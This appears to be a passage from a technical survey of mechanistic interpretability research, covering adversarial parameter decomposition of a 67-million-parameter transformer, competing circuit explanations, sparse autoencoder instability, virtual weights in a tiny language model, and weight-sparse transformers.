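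The results were less clear for the model with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Both methods split the weights going into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. Braun and colleagues had reported the same split for the weights coming out, but the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents there that always worked together as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure which answer to expect. They concluded that the earlier result was wrong, probably because the number of components to keep was badly chosen, and the newer split does reproduce the network's computations more cleanly. But this means the method helped determine the answer it was being tested against.

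It also worked on a deeper version with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers, but results for the deeper models varied with the random starting point.

### Choosing the most damaging removals

Random removals seldom include the worst combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues turned to language models, they found that a decomposition could do well under random removals and still fail badly under carefully chosen ones. Their adversarial method, published in May 2026, therefore searches for the numbers r that make the reconstruction loss as high as possible and trains the decomposition to keep the loss low even then.

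An opponent with complete freedom would make the test too strict. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels out, but an opponent that removed only the negative half would shift the output by 0.5, even if the decomposition were correct. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the opponent use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to exploit systematic faults instead of the noise in one text.

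The new method also has a stricter measure of simplicity, because a rank-one subcomponent can still combine two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is fully needed at n positions in a batch of text and not at all elsewhere, it incurs a penalty proportional to

n · log₂(1 + n)

For n = 8, this penalty is about 25.4. Two subcomponents needed at four positions each have a combined penalty of about 18.6, so the method can lower the penalty by separating the jobs.

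### A language model with 67 million parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. They split 24 tables of weights, which hold about 28 million of its 67 million parameters, and left out the tables that convert words to activations and back. The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but needed only about 10,000. The model used an average of 205 of these, about 2 percent, at each position in a text.

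Those 205 subcomponents reproduce the model only partly. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. With all the subcomponents, the loss was 2.72, and with only the important ones, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original had reached that level after 8 to 12 percent of its training, so the important subcomponents leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

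The decomposition also falls well short of the third requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed when the opponent removed supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The difference was 0.83 after 20 rounds of searching for damaging removals and 40.2 after 320 rounds. Setting all of the model's weight tables to zero gave a difference of about 67.

To decide which subcomponents matter, researchers use a second network that predicts each one's causal importance. For this model, the second network is an eight-layer transformer whose published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers can test its predictions by removing subcomponents, but they don't have an explanation of how it makes them.

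For the same number of active parts, replacing the model's perceptrons with the adversarial method's subcomponents raised the prediction loss less than replacing them with transcoders trained in the usual way. But this comparison favours the adversarial method, because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train to match each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. In one setting, the transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents.

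Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's clean activations, and when they received activations containing errors from transcoders in earlier layers, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. With subcomponents, the rise stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. This supports the view that transcoders trained in this way learn to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each perceptron does.

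The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, and the method used about the same number each time. They also compared a small decomposition with a large one. For one kind of transcoder, 57 percent of the parts in the small decomposition had several close matches in the large one, compared with 2.7 percent for subcomponents. This second test is weaker evidence, because subcomponents from different runs were not very similar to begin with.

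### Attention spread over several heads

An attention module usually consists of several heads. Each head separately computes which earlier positions to take information from. Researchers often study heads one at a time, but a single behaviour can involve many of them. Subcomponents can span all the heads in a layer.

Each head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. Two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K, produce the queries and keys. Once both tables are split into subcomponents, the attention score between the current activations x and earlier activations y is a sum over pairs:

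score = Σ (x · V_c) (U_c · U_d) (V_d · y)

Here c runs over the query subcomponents and d over the key subcomponents. The outer factors measure how strongly each position activates its subcomponent. The middle factor measures how strongly the two subcomponents interact in that head, which also depends on the distance between the positions.

One of the six heads in the model's second layer gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous word or word fragment. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active almost everywhere. Together they give recent positions higher attention scores in several heads. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution from the scores, attention to recent positions collapsed in every head where it had been high. Removing other query subcomponents had little effect on attention to those positions.

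Another pair links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mainly through two heads. The pair often mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. A researcher who assumed the model detected grammar correctly would have missed these mistakes.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction on their own. They found six, which form two easily understood paths. One carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other responds to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

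The six subcomponents can produce the answer, but they don't fully explain it, because they don't show how the full model suppresses competing answers. If the opponent chooses which of the other subcomponents to remove, the probability falls below 0.0005. With a more resistant set of 150 subcomponents, it still falls to 0.443. The same problem probably affects many published circuits, because researchers often test a circuit only by removing everything outside it at once.

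Even the larger set does not fully explain the model. The researchers measured how strongly the subcomponents in the set influence one another, but not the functions that connect them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the resulting diagram alone.

### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent captures a mechanism, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one perceptron that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced one subcomponent's column U, which determines what it outputs, with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, and it mostly handled colons elsewhere as usual.

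For comparison, the researchers trained small corrections to the same table of weights. A correction trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The experiment shows that a person can use a subcomponent to make a deliberate change, though the researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have subcomponents dedicated to them.

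### Decomposing only what is needed

Splitting a whole model takes a lot of computing power, which is wasteful if a researcher cares about only one behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, ICML 2026) looks only for the components that process chosen inputs, and uses a single large component to handle everything else.

Researchers extracted a smaller model from a four-layer transformer that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7 percent of the computation used for the transformer's published decomposition. They also deleted and rewrote memorised sequences in a 12-layer transformer, with negligible effects on other inputs. These edits are more useful than changing emoticons. However, the catch-all component remains unexplained, so the method saves computation by giving up on a complete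 account of the network.

### How much depends on the definitions?

Any decomposition depends on what counts as "few" and "simple". In the three-feature network, the column split needs fewer components per input if features usually appear alone. If all three features were usually present, the row split would need fewer, two instead of three. The row split also has fewer components in total, so it would be preferred if we counted the whole list. The weights are the same in each case, so what the method identifies as a mechanism depends partly on the inputs and on the researcher's choice of what to count.

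Bushnaq and colleagues accept much of this. They say they have no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent is and aren't confident that their penalties are the best ones. But the requirements aren't arbitrary, because whether removing a component changes the output is a fact about the network, and the third requirement rules out many splits that merely add up to the right weights.

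If those requirements determined a single answer, repeated runs should agree. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method on the language model from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The columns U on their own scored 0.48, and the rows V scored 0.52. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type.

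Some of this disagreement could be harmless. A table that passes two numbers through unchanged can be split along the horizontal and vertical axes, or along any other two perpendicular directions. The pieces differ, but they add up to the same mechanism. Grouping subcomponents into full components should remove this kind of disagreement, yet the similarity between runs after grouping was only 0.32. The researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully, so a better procedure might raise that figure. They also think there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions, and they note that calling any of them the true mechanisms assumes that realistic networks have true mechanisms.

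## Does a network have one correct explanation?

The disagreement between decompositions of the same language model raises the question of identifiability, meaning whether only one explanation fits the evidence or several do. For a small network, we can inspect every weight and compute the output for any input, so missing data would not account for any remaining ambiguity.

### Different weights, same behaviour

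Some differences between networks are harmless. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

y = 3 · ReLU(2x − 4) + 5 · ReLU(1 − x)

For x = 3, it gives 3 · 2 + 5 · 0 = 6. We can swap the order of the neurons without changing anything. We can also rescale a neuron, as in the absolute-value network, by doubling the incoming weight and bias of the one that reads 2x − 4 and halving its outgoing weight:

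y = 5 · ReLU(1 − x) + 1.5 · ReLU(4x − 8)

For x = 3, this gives 0 + 1.5 · 4 = 6 again, and the two formulas agree for every x. The 16 hidden neurons of ARC's 432-parameter network can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and each neuron has its own free scaling factor. Using these symmetries to change the parameters doesn't change the mechanism.

Apart from such symmetries, a network's outputs are often enough to work out its weights, as Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. For example, in the small network above, the graph of y against x falls with a slope of −5 until x = 1, stays flat until x = 2, and then climbs with a slope of 6. Each bend marks the point where a neuron switches on or off. The slope changes by 6 at x = 2, so the incoming and outgoing weights of the neuron that switches on there have a product of 6. Because of the scaling symmetry,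 they could be 2 and 3, or 4 and 1.5.

With more inputs, each bend becomes a boundary between regions of inputs. A first-layer neuron's boundary is flat, while a later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's, and the size of that bend gives the weight between the two neurons. Rolnick and Körding used this to recover the first layer of networks with up to four layers, including some trained on handwritten digits. They also recovered most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

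One exception occurs when an earlier neuron is inactive whenever a later one is active. A small change to the weight between them then has no effect on the output, so nobody can recover that weight exactly. The method also requires the freedom to choose any input. For example, one of the two networks that compute |x| between −1 and 1 has an extra bend at x = −1, and testing inputs inside that range won't reveal it.

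So the weights are usually well defined, but knowing them doesn't settle how to explain them. Researchers disagreed about the clock and the pizza even though they had all the weights from the start.

### An exhaustive search

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival explanations of networks small enough that they could test every circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

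They first searched for circuits by running every possible sub-network with everything else deleted and keeping those that got every answer right. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A reading passes if some cutoff divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match the gate's outputs, given the readings of the neurons that feed into that neuron.

They also worked in the other direction, writing down an algorithm for XOR and then looking for neurons that could compute each step. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on a different input. The match passed only if the network's output changed exactly as the algorithm's would when the same step's value was replaced.

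The network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 readings each and 45,543 in all. The search that began with algorithms tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

A circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how this can happen. Both of its first-layer neurons are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. Such a neuron computes "not both" if the cutoff for counting it as on is low, and "neither" if the cutoff is high. XOR is true when "not both" is true and "neither" is false, so the circuit needs one neuron to compute each, but either neuron can compute either one. Combined with similar choices in later layers, this gives 24 readings that all pass.

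The example also suggests that the multiple explanations are partly a result of the test. The activations of these neurons have three levels, depending on how many inputs are 1, but the search allowed only gates with two values. Describing the neurons as counting the 1s would account for both readings. Some of the 85 circuits may also be others with harmless connections added, since these would still count as perfect. XOR has only four input combinations, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation.

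Larger networks had more possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits.

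### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can try every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for a second one after finding the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2 and the task of completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. Their search penalised connections that earlier circuits had used, and it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that share only 96. Each circuit always favours the right name when every other connection is switched off.

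Only 11 of 7,382 connections appeared in all 20 of these circuits. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But those 11 connections alone rank the right name higher more than 90 percent of the time, so the circuits have more in common than the overlap suggests. Chen and colleagues reply that circuits for a single sentence pattern can work without the three most important of these connections.

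Circuits with different wiring may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Connections found with one group of words generally helped with the others too, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Here the search method seems to have selected from many possible wirings of one computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports circuits that were not interchangeable, so researchers have to check this case by case.

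The number of alternative explanations may also depend on how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that take two steps, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* where the model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For 28 of 32 questions across three small models, overwriting 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step made the model prefer the first-step answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was true of 13 of the 15 questions where the model's preference for the right answer was weak, but 4 of the 13 where it was strong. Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs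 a fresh test.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

Researchers once hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would produce a canonical list of the features a model uses. Such a list would be unique and complete, and its features would not break down any further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

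One test for completeness added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If a feature helped the smaller autoencoder reconstruct GPT-2's activations more accurately, it carried information the smaller one lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller one already had that information, which was now counted twice. In the autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

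Larger autoencoders have a different fault, which is that they can learn combinations of features instead of the separate features. Suppose a network represents circles, squares and triangles that are red, green or blue. Six features, one for each shape and colour, can describe every object with two active at a time. Nine features such as "blue square" need only one active at a time, and autoencoders are trained to keep few features active. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large one and found many such combinations. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people and Germany, but also one for words starting with a capital E. The breakdown is rough, since the second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the original features.

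Even at a fixed size, the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those weights in an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, and just 30 percent of the features were the same. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear carry most of the useful information. The unstable features matter little individually, and different runs seem to divide the same small regions of activation space along different axes.

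### Judging by use or adding stricter tests

One option is to accept that a network can have more than one valid explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe motion in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues point out that we could likewise judge explanations of networks by whether they help us predict or control behaviour. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest trying autoencoders of several sizes and picking whichever suits the task. This is reasonable if researchers say what the explanation is for. But two explanations that are equally useful on ordinary inputs can disagree about rare ones, and someone worried about rare failures needs to know which to believe.

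Stricter tests would rule out some of the competing explanations. Choosing the simplest still left more than one in the XOR experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an explanation because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Many of the perfect XOR circuits might fail such a test, because the researchers had only checked that each one works alone. Causal scrubbing and the adversarial removals that Bushnaq and colleagues use already go partway toward this requirement. Méloux and colleagues warn that even meeting it in full may not narrow the explanations to one.

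### When are two explanations the same?

We can count explanations only if we know when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two ways of assigning roles to neurons in the XOR circuit would then count as one explanation, provided we don't care which neuron has which role.

To allow for approximate matches, they define a distance between explanations. They measure how far each network that implements one explanation is from the nearest network that implements the other, do the same in the other direction, and take the largest result. For the sets of numbers {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 7}, the distance would be 4, because 7 is 4 away from 3, the nearest number in the other set.

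Nobody can list every network that implements an explanation, so their practical test, Congruity, uses samples. It doesn't require anyone to know the explanations. Given two networks, P and Q, it makes variants of each by altering parts outside the circuit for the task. It then checks whether P's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of Q, and does the same for Q. If P and Q work in the same way, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. The score is

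1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, with two comparisons in each, and s is the number of comparisons in which a network was closer to its own variant. Over 100 rounds, s = 104 gives a score of 0.96 and s = 190 gives 0.1.

This score separated Sun and Toneva's hand-written sorting algorithms from the counting ones. They also tried it on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

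The test is awkward because someone has to find a circuit before deciding which parts of the network to alter. If a rival circuit runs through the parts assumed to be irrelevant, altering them may change how the network works.

Equivalence also depends on how much detail an explanation contains. Every XOR network implements the explanation "it computes XOR", but only one network implements an explanation that lists every weight. Sun and Toneva argue that any useful definition of equivalence has to fix a level of detail first. The dispute about the clock and the pizza was also about which level of detail to use.

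### Rules for drawing conclusions

Hu and colleagues argue that the field needs explicit rules for getting from an experiment to a claim about a mechanism. One of their principles is that every result depends on how the researchers measured it, as another of Yavuz's experiments illustrates. When a small model answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons therefore seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs whatever the question is, although someone who had only zeroed them could have concluded that they hold facts about capitals.

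Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat the level of description as a hypothesis. A study that starts with single neurons will produce an explanation in terms of neurons, even if the computation is organised across a larger group. Researchers who know what each part does must still work out how the parts depend on one another. For example, a brain region that prepares movements in mice has a left and a right half. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in the time available. This suggested that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

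The last principle is to look for what stays the same when the network, the training run or the task changes, and to revise the level of description to match. For example, the individual autoencoder features are unstable, but the space they span stays the same.

A more modest proposal in *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) is that papers making causal claims should state the assumptions under which an experiment singles out one mechanism, and test at least one of them. For example, copying activations from one run to another assumes that the copy doesn't activate a pathway that is normally idle. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for another 30, but the people checking those worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely show whether a paper had such a section.

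### What non-uniqueness leaves intact

If many circuits can reproduce a behaviour, finding one doesn't show that the network works that way, or that removing the circuit would remove the behaviour. When Chen and colleagues cut any one of the three most important connections for the name task, GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 99.8 percent or higher. It fell to about 31 percent only when they cut two or more.

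A correct prediction about an intervention stays correct even if several explanations fit the network. If overwriting 12 neurons turns "Scar" into "Simba", that remains true no matter how many other groups of neurons could do the same. Similarly, an explanation that has been refuted stays refuted, however many rival explanations there are.

Researchers can also rely on whatever the remaining explanations have in common. For example, in both the clock and pizza accounts, a network depends on particular frequencies.

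ARC's standard doesn't require an explanation to be unique. If two quite different explanations can each be used to estimate accurately from the weights how often a network fails, either one meets the standard.

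## How much of a tiny language model can be read from its weights?

Researchers can write their own algorithms for modular addition or for finding the second-largest number, then compare them with a network that does the same task. Nobody has such an algorithm for predicting the next word of ordinary text, so someone reading a language model's weights often has only a vague idea of what to look for.

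The language models that people can describe completely are extremely small. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) presents one with a vocabulary of 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), which form 144 ordered pairs. It represents each token with only two numbers, so all 12 fit on a flat graph. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by the Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), examines a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which form almost 17 million ordered pairs. That model has 2.9 million parameters and learned from about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code.

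### Virtual weights and interference weights

This transformer represents each token as a list of 256 numbers, which it writes to the residual stream. Each possible next token has its own list of 256 numbers for reading the stream. The direct effect of the current token on a next token's score is the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up:

virtual weight = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₅₆r₂₅₆

where w is the list that the current token writes and r is the list that the next token reads. The weight is "virtual" because the model doesn't store it as a parameter.

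The 17 million virtual weights between tokens are computed from only about 2 million stored numbers, so training can't set each virtual weight separately. Making one large tends to make others large too, much as each feature in the pentagon of five overlaps with its two neighbours. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it results from this sharing and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

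The main example is the name of a neurotransmitter, "ACETYLCHOLINE". Just before the end of the word, the current token is "IN" and the correct next token is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

The model predicts "E" anyway because it adds up the scores from several paths. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the multilayer perceptron to "ATION", but only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three.

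To calculate virtual weights for the whole model, Turner and colleagues replaced the perceptron with a transcoder with 4,096 features. They multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores, including those that run through the four attention heads. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Once they added back the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gave the same outputs as the original.

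### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A virtual weight can be large and still make almost no difference. Turner and colleagues therefore measure a weight's effectiveness, which is roughly how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight w that feeds directly into the score of token j, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

Here s is how active the weight's source is (for "IN", it is 1 when the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise), and p is the probability the model gives j. If w and s are both 1 and p is 0.3, this comes to 0.105. If p is instead 0.0001, it comes to 0.00005, about 2,000 times less, so raising the score of a very unlikely token rarely matters.

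Effectiveness doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Helpfulness does, because it is the average rise in the loss when someone removes the weight:

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · c]

where c is 1 if j is the true next token and 0 if it isn't. With w = 1, s = 1 and p = 0.5, the logarithm is −0.38. If j is the true next token, removing the weight raises the loss by 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If j is wrong, removing it lowers the loss by 0.38. The weight is therefore helpful if j is right more than 38 percent of the time in such cases.

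For the weight from "IN" to "utions", c is always 0 in the training data, so the weight can only do harm. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", so it does very little. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also capitalised endings.

Sorting weights by size sometimes gives sensible results. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connect to pieces of Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness helps but doesn't always remove the harmful weights from among the helpful ones. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, it moves some strange connections to Arabic script down the list but leaves other harmful weights in place.

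Another feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in repetitive blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, so position has little net effect. The most effective inputs are negative weights from other kinds of white space. Attention pushes the feature towards activating when the surrounding text looks like code, and the negative weights keep it off unless the current token is a line break.

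### Fifty million weights left to read

If most virtual weights were interference, researchers could remove them and read the few that were left. Turner and colleagues tried this, starting with the least effective weights. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. (A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit. A rise of 0.1 means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by about a tenth of its value.)

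That makes the model only slightly worse, but 15 percent of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the model's number of parameters. When the researchers kept only 1 percent, which is close to the number of parameters, the model became much worse.

A better way of ranking the weights would probably make little difference. Helpfulness is the most direct measure available but takes a lot of computation, so the researchers estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6 percent of them were helpful. Even if we count only the statistically clear cases, the whole model has tens of millions of helpful weights.

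An estimated 2.4 percent of the virtual weights, about 8 million, provide 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 percent provide 99 percent. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could have a different effect.

Filtering works much better in a toy model where researchers know which connections the task needs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a learned ranking of that model's virtual weights. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, as expected if the rest were interference.

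### Training a model to have few connections

Another approach is to train a model with fewer weights to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each table of weights and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept, usually over the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero.

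They tested the models on 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. In a sparse model, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

The simplest circuit closes a string. In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and likewise for single quotes. The model does this in four steps:

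1. It reads the token that contains the opening quote.
2. Two neurons in the first perceptron respond to that token. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
4. A positive signal raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative one raises the score of a closing single quote.

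The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and fits in one diagram. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in all, 32 of which are outside the circuit. The circuit explains how the model closes these strings, but not everything those components do in other text.

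One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average is high enough. This is an unreliable way to count, since two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets on long nested lists. The complete model, not just the circuit, made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

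Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improves both, but OpenAI's researchers have found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They analysed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges, of the sparse models, that "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted".

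A sparse model might still help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. They changed the quote signal in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to carry the change over to the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with line endings had a weaker effect.

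### Small circuits that the model may not use

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks, and the circuits looked readable. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, a pattern that makes no sense in English. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

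Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the circuits gave it almost none, so they had not reproduced the model's method even though they had reproduced its answers on the original sentences.

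Drori attributes the problem to the method of searching for circuits, not to sparse training. Removed parts were set to zero instead of to their averages, which produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the causal scrubbing standard. The successful prediction about long lists is stronger evidence than the size of any circuit because it concerns the whole model.

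### Describing one weight at a time

Both studies started from chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead picked weights at random and tried to describe when each one matters in any text.

They set a weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and found the places where its predictions changed most. They gave these places, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a large language model, which wrote about 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

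To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then did the reverse:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − normal loss) / D

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule doesn't apply − normal loss) / D

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

D is the rise in loss from removing the weight everywhere. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the "import" or "from" rule had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of the text.

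The researchers then checked each rule on text that hadn't been used to write it. The strictest test required a rule to do reliably well across ten more samples.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
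| Ordinary, trained on general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say in summary that 12 to 31 percent of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, although the table gives a wider range. All these figures cover nonzero weights in the perceptrons. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they share a design. Of those two, the sparse model has a rate about six times higher on the strictest test.

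The percentages depend a lot on the method. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The results also depend on how much text the rules can use. For example, one weight in the quote circuit lowers the chance of a closing quote while a string is still open. For this weight, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. Weights that depend on grammar, meaning or distant text would fail this test even if they could be described simply in English.

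A rule that passes also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even so, rules for individual weights can reveal details that a label for a whole neuron hides. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and separate weights feeding into it handle numbers with one, two and three digits.

### What are the unread weights doing?

Some virtual weights, such as the one from "IN" to "utions", are clearly noise. Removing 70 percent of the virtual weights barely raises the loss, which suggests that many more are noise too. But noise can't account for the tens of millions of virtual weights that lower the loss.

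Those weights could be many small rules, each slightly useful in a few contexts, or a few larger rules that look complicated because researchers have divided the model into the wrong units. For example, if any of 100 tokens that end a word can come before any of 100 tokens that start one, listing every pair takes 10,000 connections. A feature for "a word has just ended" reduces that to 200, with 100 going in and 100 coming out. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units of this kind would leave far fewer weights to read, but they haven't found them. Parameter components are another candidate, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that nobody has tested the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model on a case where the interference is known.

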